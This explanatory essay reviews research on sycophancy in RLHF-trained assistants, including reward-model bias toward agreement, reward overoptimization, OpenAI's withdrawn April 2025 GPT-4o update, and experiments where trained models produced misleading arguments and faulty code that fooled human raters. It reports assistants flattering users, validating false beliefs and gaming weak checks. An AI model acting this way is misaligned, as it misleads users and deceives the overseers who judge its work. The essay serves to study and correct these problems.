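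Any single feature changed the probability of winning by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. A lead of 56% to 44% corresponds to a score gap of 0.24, which in the worked example would raise agreement from 30% to 83% at β = 10. But that calculation holds everything else equal, and raters also rewarded truthfulness, which works against agreement when the user is wrong.

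When Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the reward model behind Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They also used the same reward model to select answers after adding a request for truthful responses to the conversation. The selected answers were more truthful than those selected without the request, so the original scores had favoured some less truthful answers.

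These data did not separate agreement with false beliefs from agreement with true beliefs, which a good answer often requires. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, made that distinction in three sets of human ratings, using a language model to judge whether each claim was valid and how agreeable each answer was. Besides HH-RLHF, they examined Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers from competing models, and Community Alignment, which gathers ratings from five countries to study differences in values.

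In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 points. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third, close to the 60% and 52% in the worked example. However, much of this preference for agreement was appropriate. In HH-RLHF, for instance, the difference was 14.5 points when the user had made a valid factual claim.

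The datasets differed most on invalid moral claims, such as a user's poor justification for mistreating a friend. The more agreeable answer led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment. The direction of the bias can therefore vary with the raters, prompts and instructions, although a 2.3-point margin is weak evidence of a reversal.

*ELEPHANT* (2025), a study of social sycophancy, compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. Raters may like a gentle tone without wanting the assistant to accept a mistaken premise, but a reward model trained on their choices may not distinguish the two.

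Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe a related way that unbiased raters could produce a biased reward model. If most users in a dataset are right, raters will correctly prefer the answers that agree with them, and the reward model may learn to score agreement highly in general. Replacing the raters would not help, since they made no mistake. Developers would need to add comparisons in which the user is wrong, or give such comparisons more weight.

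### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on factual questions to which they had added a user's wrong guess, or a challenge ("Are you sure?") to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 answers supporting the user's view and 64 correcting the user. They then scored the answers with three publicly available reward models, which had 0.4 to 7 billion parameters and were trained on human comparisons.

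On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The proportion was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no less biased. On the remaining 60 to 70%, the correcting answers scored higher, and the theory predicts that optimisation will make the model more accurate there.

To check this, the researchers used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. A larger N means more optimisation pressure. They used a different language model from the one that had written the 128 answers, and grouped the prompts by the gap they had already measured. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative gap, as predicted. The second model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

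This is good evidence for the link between a reward gap and the direction of drift, but weaker evidence about how often such gaps occur in models' normal answers. The instructions may have made the agreeing answers more encouraging or confident, and reward models may score that style higher whatever the content. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this, and did not control for length or emotional tone. Some prompts also contain no false belief to correct, such as one in which the user asks the assistant for its favourite colour and guesses blue.

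The theory explains how preference training changes a model, but not how much of an assistant's sycophancy begins there. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three families of open models, using three benchmarks. One benchmark tests whether a model abandons a correct answer when challenged, another whether it adopts the user's opinions, and the third whether it protects the user's self-image when giving advice. The models were already highly sycophantic after learning to imitate example answers, before any preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

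Findings differ on whether models give way to a user's objection before they have learned to act as assistants. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found this behaviour largely absent at that stage in 13 models, but Yang and colleagues' models abandoned correct answers at the same stage in 59 to 78% of cases. The two groups tested for the behaviour in different ways, but both found it in models that had learned only from example answers.

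These results are consistent with the theory, but they imply a limit on what better raters can achieve. The model's 30% agreement at the start of the worked example most likely comes from earlier training. One of the three models that Yang and colleagues studied already agreed with users' opinions about 92% of the time after the imitation stage, which left little room for a further rise. The direction of change also varied, and two of the three model families became less likely to abandon correct answers during preference training, as one would expect if their data favoured correction on such questions. Yang and colleagues studied methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model, so their results may not carry over to RLHF under strong optimisation pressure.

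### Raters who judge answers to their own prompts

Raters might prefer agreement because they find it kind or polite, or because they share the user's mistake and so take the agreeing answer for the correct one. The second explanation leads Shapira and colleagues to conjecture that independent raters would produce a less sycophantic reward model than people who judge answers to their own prompts. People who write the prompts always share the beliefs expressed in them, while independent raters often don't.

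The paper does not test this conjecture. The differences Bhattacharjee and colleagues found between datasets give it some support, since Chatbot Arena's voters write their own prompts and showed by far the strongest preference for agreement on invalid moral claims. But the datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions. HH-RLHF's raters also wrote their own side of the conversation, and their preference was much weaker. They were paid to play a user and may have cared less about being right than someone describing a real quarrel.

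A direct test would give the same pairs of answers and the same instructions to the user who wrote the prompt and to independent raters. It should include both common and rare misconceptions. Many people believe that muscle turns into fat, so independent raters would often make the same mistake as the user. They should do better on an error in the user's own arithmetic, which they have no reason to share.

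### A penalty on agreement

If unbiased raters are unavailable, developers could correct the reward instead. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from making sycophancy worse. They require that, on prompts with a false belief, the trained model agrees no more often than the starting model did. Among all models that satisfy this requirement, they choose the one closest to the result of ordinary RLHF, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. That model is what RLHF would produce with the reward

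r_corrected = r − λ · A

where A is 1 if the answer agrees with the false belief and 0 otherwise. The size of the penalty is

λ = max(0, (1/β) · ln(m₁ / m₀))

where m₁ is the average of exp(β · r) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. In the worked example, m₁/m₀ is exp(0.405β), so λ is 0.405 at every level of pressure. Subtracting it cancels the gap exactly, and the model goes on agreeing 30% of the time. The correction prevents an increase but leaves the sycophancy that was there before.

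Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a version with one λ for all prompts that contain a false belief. This version keeps average agreement at its starting level, but it can be too weak for some prompts and too strong for others. They have not tested either version in training, but they cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

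The penalty depends on a reliable detector of agreement. Mild agreement is hard to tell from neutrality, because users often imply a belief without stating it and an answer can endorse that belief through what it leaves out. Optimisation will also favour any agreeing answers that the detector misses. Suppose the detector catches 80% of agreeing answers in the worked example. At β = 10, a penalty of 0.405 then reduces agreement only from 96% to 84%. Even an unlimited penalty would leave agreement at 83%, because the model could still give the agreeing answers that the detector misses.

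The correction also has to apply only when the user is wrong, because otherwise it would penalize the assistant for confirming a true belief. A person or another system must therefore identify which beliefs are false. This is feasible for test questions with known answers, but in ordinary conversations it requires the same knowledge that the raters lacked.

### When the raters make no mistakes

A reward model only approximates the raters' judgement, and optimisation can exploit its errors even if the raters are perfect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher, so the labels contained no mistakes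 or disagreement. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model against each of these reward models and tracked the gold model's score.

The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the copy's own score kept rising. For best-of-N selection, the improvement in the gold score followed the formula

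R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

where d is the square root of the divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the size of the copy and the amount of training data. The gain is greatest at d = a/(2b) and has disappeared completely by d = a/b. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with the logarithm of d in place of the second d.

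One question in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten candidate answers, a copy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 100 candidates, the copy picked a sentence about tornadoes. The copy's score for its pick rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell to −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic, however. With 30,000 candidates, the copy picked an answer about potholes that the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge, though most people would rate the sponge higher. The gold model was a faultless rater only because the experiment defined its scores as the target.

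Random error in the copy does not explain the fall. Suppose the copy's score were the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Selecting for a high score would then partly select answers whose noise happened to be high. If the gold score and the noise varied equally, only half of the apparent improvement would be real, but more selection would never make the answers worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simpler case, a copy that adds the same constant to every score. Every score is wrong, but the copy does no harm because it still ranks the answers perfectly.

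A fall can occur only if the errors favour particular kinds of answer. Gao and colleagues suggest that a copy might learn from its training data that longer answers are better, and keep rewarding length after the extra words have stopped helping. The covariance result of Shapira and colleagues describes the same process for agreement instead of length.

The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model did not solve the problem either. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had the same effect as stopping earlier and did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. More data and larger copies did help. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the copies did little better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons made a substantial difference, but going through the same comparisons four times did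 not help.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much additional comparisons help. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, copies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each copy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-N selection could reach with N up to 8,192. This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a quantity that rises by only 41% between 1,000 and 1,000,000 comparisons. For the smallest copies, the plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, but returns diminish quickly under either fit.

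The researchers repeated the experiment with noisy labels, 33.6% of which differed from the gold model's true preference. The peak still grew in the same way, though the fit was slightly looser. More careful raters may raise the peak at a given number of comparisons, but adding comparisons still brings diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues also conclude that the safe amount of optimisation, measured as divergence from the starting model, should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Increasing the comparisons from 1,000 to 1,000,000 would justify about twice the divergence.

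Developers can also collect fresh ratings as the model changes. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that training a new reward model for each of k rounds, while covering the same total distance, adds b · d · ln(k) to the final gold score under reinforcement learning. Five rounds, about as many as Bai and colleagues carried out, would add 1.6 · b · d. Fresh ratings help only with the reward model's errors in copying the raters' preferences. If the raters prefer agreement 52% of the time, each new round of ratings will reward it again.

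## When users themselves are the raters

Users have advantages as raters because they know what they wanted, live with the result, and rate answers for free. In spring 2025, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, far more than any company could hire to compare answers. But when a question concerns the user's own conduct or beliefs, the user has a personal stake in what the answer says.

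### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company believes went wrong.

OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals. These reflect, for example, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The company chooses the signals and how much each counts. The April update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of user feedback and ChatGPT's memory of its users. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based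 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT's users.

OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The clicks probably added to the shift, because users sometimes favour more agreeable answers. The company did not say how it weighted the signals, but a made-up example shows how much the weights can matter. Suppose the raters behind the primary signal prefer candid answers to flattering ones 55% of the time, which puts candour 0.20 points ahead in that signal. Suppose also that users prefer the flattering answers 60% of the time, which puts flattery 0.41 points ahead in a signal based on their feedback.

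| Share of users' feedback in the total reward | Answers that lead | Flattering answers after training (30% before, β = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Candid, by 0.08 | 16% |
| 50% | Flattering, by 0.10 | 54% |

The direction of training reverses once users' feedback makes up about a third of the reward, although nobody's judgement has changed.

OpenAI's checks before the launch did not stop the update. The new version did well on the standard test questions, and people seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length. Some said that its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. None of the launch checks tested for sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discourages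 it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored how people used the model and what they said about it, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

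Users acted as raters twice, first through the clicks used in training and then through the A/B test. The test relied partly on the same kind of click, so a bias towards flattery would have raised both the model's reward and its test result. The staff testers knew the Model Spec well and were judging the model against it. They vaguely noticed a problem, but OpenAI gave their judgement too little weight. OpenAI therefore already had better raters, but it lacked a rule for what to do when they disagreed with users.

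The incident is weaker evidence about the clicks themselves. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and the update changed several things at once. OpenAI did not report training the same update without the new reward, which would have shown how much of the sycophancy came from users' feedback. It also monitored user feedback, among other signals, after the launch, so users probably helped expose the problem as well as cause it.

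In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A few days later it added that it would test for sycophancy before launches, and that concerns about a model's behaviour could block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. Most of these measures change how much each judgement counts. OpenAI also accepted responsibility for interpreting users' feedback correctly, thereby treating the feedback as evidence and keeping the authority for itself.

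### Which conversations users approve of

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's data from its own assistant, Claude, to study conversations that could leave people with less control over their own beliefs and choices. They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

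A transcript seldom reveals someone's values or what they did afterwards. The researchers therefore measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning the risk that a conversation has one of these effects. It takes three forms:

- **Reality distortion:** the assistant may give the user false beliefs, for example by confirming that the government is plotting against them.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user leaves moral judgements to the assistant, such as whether they are a good person.
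- **Action distortion:** the user hands over personal decisions or actions, for example by sending a partner messages that the assistant wrote word for word.

The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another graded the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's.

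Severe cases were rare. The most common was severe potential for reality distortion, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two forms each occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any form was much more common when people discussed relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than when they discussed software (under 1%). The assistant most often risked distorting someone's view of reality by sycophantically validating what they already believed, and it seldom invented falsehoods.

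Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than rated conversations overall. This pattern held for all three forms and was consistent across subjects.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Where users had adopted a false belief, the share of thumbs-up ratings was again above average. Where they had acted against their own values or accepted a judgement that wasn't theirs, it was well below average. Users in these conversations often expressed regret, for example by saying "it wasn't me" about a message they had sent. Users who still believe a falsehood have no reason to mark it down, whereas those who know that advice has hurt them can do so.

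But a high rating does not prove that the user made a mistake. Someone who asks for help with a difficult message and receives a good one has handed over a personal task and may be better off for it. Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings could reflect a lasting human desire to defer to others. The ratings also cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. They come only from people who choose to leave them. In the rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common during 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the assistant, its users or the group of people who leave ratings had changed.

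In a separate test, Sharma and colleagues examined a preference model (another name for a reward model) about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had trained the preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers had a language model write 3,600 conversations that might lead an assistant to give a disempowering answer, and kept the 360 that did so most reliably. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each. The researchers then used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, and counted how often the chosen answer was disempowering.

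Letting the preference model choose from more answers neither reduced the share of disempowering answers nor raised it much. For comparison, the researchers simulated one selector that avoided such answers whenever it could and another that picked them whenever it could. The preference model behaved like neither. It didn't favor disempowering answers as strongly as users' clicks might have suggested, but it often passed over a better alternative. Training with this preference model alone would probably leave the assistant's existing tendency toward such answers roughly unchanged.

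That conclusion is tentative. The researchers chose prompts because they caused trouble, so the prompts do not represent ordinary use. The model that classified the answers sometimes gave different labels to answers with no apparent difference, or changed the label because an answer ended with a phrase such as "but you know best". Choosing among 32 answers also applies only mild optimisation pressure, with a divergence from the starting model of at most about 2.5, so a bias too small to see at that level could still grow in a longer training run.

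### When the user may be in the wrong

Experiments can assign people to receive different answers, which isn't possible when studying clicks on a live product. Cheng, Lee and colleagues did this for advice about personal conflicts in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026). They first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do.

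Their best-known result is that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The paper's detailed figures imply that this means 49 percentage points:

| Type of prompt | Humans endorse the action | Models endorse the action |
|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 39% | about 87% (48 points more) |
| Posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
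| Statements about potentially harmful actions | No human answers collected | 47% |

The increases of 48, 51 and 47 percentage points average 48.7. A 49 per cent increase on the human rate of 39% would give only 58%. The human rate for the Reddit posts is zero because the study used only posts where the human verdict went against the poster. The rates for general advice and harmful actions exclude answers that took no explicit position. For general advice, the typical model took an explicit position on only 885 of 3,027 questions, so its 87% endorsement rate applies to those answers and not to all of them.

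The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined they had written a Reddit post whose readers had found the writer at fault. They read a reply that either approved or disapproved of the writer's behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. One chatbot had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had to treat them as the opposite, according to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, which has the same title.

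People who received approval felt more strongly that they had been right, by 2.0 and 1.5 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined conflicts and by 1.0 point in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.5 and 1.0 points in the imagined conflicts and by 0.5 points in the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

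Participants nevertheless rated the approving answers 9 to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the approving AI 6 to 9% more in the first and third experiments, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Many called it "objective" or "fair". In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply. These participants rated it higher than those who believed it came from an AI, but approval affected both groups' judgement of the conflict equally.

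The two kinds of experiment have different weaknesses. The real conflicts involved the participants' own feelings, but nobody knew who had been at fault. Some participants may have been right, and because the disapproving chatbot would have condemned them anyway, they would have shown good judgement by preferring the other one. In the imagined conflicts, outside readers had found the writer at fault, so a preference for approval is better evidence that people reward bad advice. But those participants had no relationship of their own at stake.

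Neither kind of experiment included a neutral answer, because people in the researchers' trials often took neutral replies as approval. We therefore can't tell whether approval made people more stubborn or disapproval made them more apologetic. A later study by some of the same researchers, *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. The researchers report that among 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. These measures differ from willingness to apologise, but the result suggests that disapproval may account for part of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found.

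### When people can choose their chatbot

Ibrahim and colleagues also let people compare chatbots directly. Each of 500 participants discussed a personal situation with three versions of GPT-4o, in random order and without labels. One affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. After three turns with each, participants chose which one they would most like to keep talking to.

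A majority (54.6%) chose the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected by chance. They were more likely than other participants to say that their chosen chatbot had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging version more often said that it gave the most objective advice. A developer who trained on these choices would record only which version each person chose, and so couldn't distinguish feeling understood from receiving good advice.

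The preference may partly reflect how the researchers built the alternatives. They made the neutral version by having a second model remove validating language from the answers, which may have made them sound flat. Also, 45.4% of participants did not choose the sycophantic version, even though it was friendly to them.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the main evidence on the other side. In the study, 1,510 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, including how much money to invest, how much to give a stranger and how much tax someone owed. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. Half of the conversations used GPT-4o and half used the newer GPT-5.2.

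Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning. With the additional instruction, the figure rose to 77%. Yet talking to the ordinary chatbot brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. It also made their answers more accurate when a question had a correct answer. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected such conversations to push people further apart. The more sycophantic chatbot brought people only 0.03 standard deviations closer, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

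Participants, if anything, disliked the additional sycophancy. On a five-point scale, they rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again, though that difference could easily be due to chance. In this experiment, users' approval favored the better chatbot, the one that gave them more balanced information. The differences are tiny, but training could amplify them.

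Participants expressed a clearer preference between the two underlying models. They rated GPT-5.2 more useful than GPT-4o by 0.18 points and asked for it again about 5.6 points more often. The models differ in many ways, so this is weak evidence about sycophancy itself, but it shows that users reward other qualities too.

Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy since 2024. We would expect such a trend if users' approval were steadily pushing companies towards flattery. Almost three quarters of these models were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot. But companies may be holding sycophancy down by other means. OpenAI said its primary reward signal had done this before April 2025.

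### Why the experiments disagree

The three groups of researchers asked people to compare different things:

| Study | Choice of chatbot or answer | Subject | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Approving or disapproving | Conflicts with other people | Approving |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Affirming, neutral or challenging | Personal situations | Affirming |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary or more sycophantic | Mostly economic decisions | Ordinary, by a small margin |

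Differences in how sycophantic the chatbots were could explain much of the disagreement. People may like an assistant more as it becomes more supportive, up to a point, and then start to find it empty or annoying. Users would then prefer an approving chatbot to a hostile one, but they would also prefer an ordinary chatbot that already supports them to one that does little else. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level of validation that users like best. If so, training on users' approval would make a blunt assistant more flattering, but only up to the level users like best, which would fall short of extreme flattery and may not produce the best advice.

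The subject probably matters as well. In many of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, participants earned more money for better decisions, so they had a reason to want the right answer, as someone estimating a tax bill does. A person describing a quarrel with a friend also wants to feel like a decent person. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that sycophancy may have stronger effects on questions closer to people's identity, and they found that participants were less likely to want a chatbot's help with moral decisions than with other kinds.

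Timing cannot explain the disagreement, because all three groups asked for ratings or choices soon after the conversations. But it does affect what a rating can capture. In another experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot about personal matters 12 times over three weeks. Those with the sycophantic version consistently rated the conversations more helpful than those with the neutral version did, and felt increasingly understood. By the end they were also slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). That difference is small and came from an exploratory measure. If it is real, the participants did not mark the chatbot down for it, perhaps because nothing in their experience connected the two.

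Waiting longer before asking users for a rating helps only when they notice a bad result and trace it back to the advice. A user who regrets sending a message can do this, but one who has come to expect too much understanding from friends may blame the friends instead.

### What independent raters would and would not change

Independent raters would not be defending their own conduct, and the Reddit posts give some idea of the difference this could make. Readers of the forum judged the writers to be at fault, but participants who imagined themselves as the writers gave higher ratings to replies that took the writers' side. The comparison is loose because the forum's readers judged behaviour and the participants judged replies, but it fits the conjecture that people are less reliable when they rate answers to their own prompts.

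The participants in the same experiments had no part in the original quarrels, yet imagining themselves in the writer's place was enough to make them favour approval. A company that hires independent raters to remove this bias may therefore recreate it by telling them to choose the answer the user would find most helpful. Asking raters whether the advice is fair to both people in the conflict would keep them further from the user's point of view.

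Some errors would remain whatever instructions raters were given, including misconceptions they share with users. An independent rater also reads the same one-sided account of the quarrel that the assistant read, and cannot ask the friend what happened. The preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested illustrates that a model can avoid a strong bias towards disempowering answers without correcting one.

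Independent raters would also lack information that users have. An outsider can tell whether a message to a former partner is polite, but only the sender can tell that it doesn't sound like them. Users also know whether a recipe failed or the assistant misunderstood their question. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But rewarding a model for avoiding every thumbs-down would still penalise corrections that annoyed people. It would be safer to use thumbs-downs to find conversations for someone else to examine, and let that person decide whether the answer was bad or merely unwelcome.

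Finally, a company that removes users' ratings from training can still use them elsewhere in development. If it trains several models on independent ratings and releases the one users like best in an A/B test, it is still selecting for users' approval. This selection is much weaker than in training, because the company chooses among a few models rather than millions of answers. But it happens again with every update, and people who receive approval from a model say they are more likely to come back.

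## Skilled raters and answers that are hard to check

Independent raters aren't defending their own conduct, but they can still approve a wrong answer because it looks right. A company might hire people who know the subject, give them more time, pay them for accuracy or let another AI model help them. These measures work only if raters can then find the errors a model makes after training, which may be harder to spot than the ones it made before.

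### What experienced raters missed

Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two language models with 7 billion parameters, much weaker than today's assistants. They trained the models to maximise only an automatic imitation of human raters' verdicts, and separately measured that imitation, the raters' actual verdicts and whether the answers were correct.

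One model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words), choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote Python programs to solve competition problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of a problem's automatic unit tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

For the reading questions, the researchers trained the model against two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and the other on Chatbot Arena votes on all sorts of prompts. For the programs, the researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot study usually wrote two or three simple tests of their own, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest unit tests. This reward correlated with the raters' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated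 with one another (0.63).

The researchers hired 35 people on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, to judge the reading answers. All were native English speakers, and most were teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage, though few people can read 3,700 words in that time. Ten students judged the programs. All had experience with Python, and most studied computer science or electronic engineering. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. During an earlier training round for both groups, the researchers dropped people who were careless, cheated or agreed blindly with the model.

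The raters also earned more for accuracy, with $3 for a correct verdict on a reading answer and $1.50 for a wrong one. For programs, the pay ranged from $9 for a fully confident correct verdict to $1 for a fully confident wrong one. The raters judged answers to 250 questions per task, from the model before and after training, without knowing which version had written them.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | False-positive rate |
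|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three runs. The researchers calculated the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted as right, only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. In the first run, raters ended up doing worse than chance.

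The raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, yet nine of the ten made more mistakes. Training had made the wrong answers more convincing. The arguments were more consistent and seemed better supported, and the faulty programs were harder to read and passed the simple tests that raters tended to write.

In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with correctness itself as the reward, so that a program had to pass every unit test, and collected human judgements on 160 of the questions. This time the answers became more correct. Approval rose only slightly or even fell, and the false-positive rate rose much less than before. The models had therefore become misleading because the original reward checked less than the researchers wanted, not because of reinforcement learning by itself. For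 the programs, a rater with a tool that ran all 34 tests would have supplied the missing checks, although somebody had to write those tests first.

### Doubts about the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code behind these results and found that the reward models for the reading task never received the story. The model being trained received only the beginning, which in 86 to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. Under those conditions, a model can hardly learn to answer correctly, and a reward model can only favour arguments that sound right.

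Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, but supplied the full stories, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original set-up. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose. The newer model or the reasoning may therefore have contributed to the improvement, along with the full stories.

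Wen and colleagues told their critics that the limited information was part of the design, because real raters cannot check everything either. That is true of a rater with three minutes, but the human raters could at least search the passage, which the reward model could not do. The reading figures therefore show what can happen when a reward is computed without access to the facts, but they are weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces such behaviour.

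The programming result is more reliable, though its size is uncertain. The model received incomplete descriptions of roughly a third of the problems, and a strict limit on program length may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. The control experiment probably had the same limitations, in which case they cannot explain the whole effect. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this task or repeat any of the human judgements. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF also raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, while increasing empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that are literally true but misleading.

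Wen and colleagues did not compare raters of different skill or vary the time limits. Expert programmers with an hour for each program would probably have caught more errors, but the experiment cannot show how many more, or whether further training of the model would have produced errors that even they missed.

### How a less accurate model can win more approval

Suppose that raters approve every correct answer and also approve some of the wrong ones. If c is the share of answers that are correct and f is the false-positive rate, then

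approval = c + (1 − c) · f

With the two false-positive rates from the programming task, a model that is right 70% of the time and has the lower rate earns

0.70 + 0.30 × 0.296 = 78.9%

and a model that is right 60% of the time and has the higher rate earns

0.60 + 0.40 × 0.479 = 79.2%

A developer who compared the two models by approval would choose the one that makes a third more mistakes. This example is hypothetical, since correctness stayed about the same in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Real raters also reject some correct answers, and their false-positive rate may be higher on questions that both versions got wrong than on easier ones.

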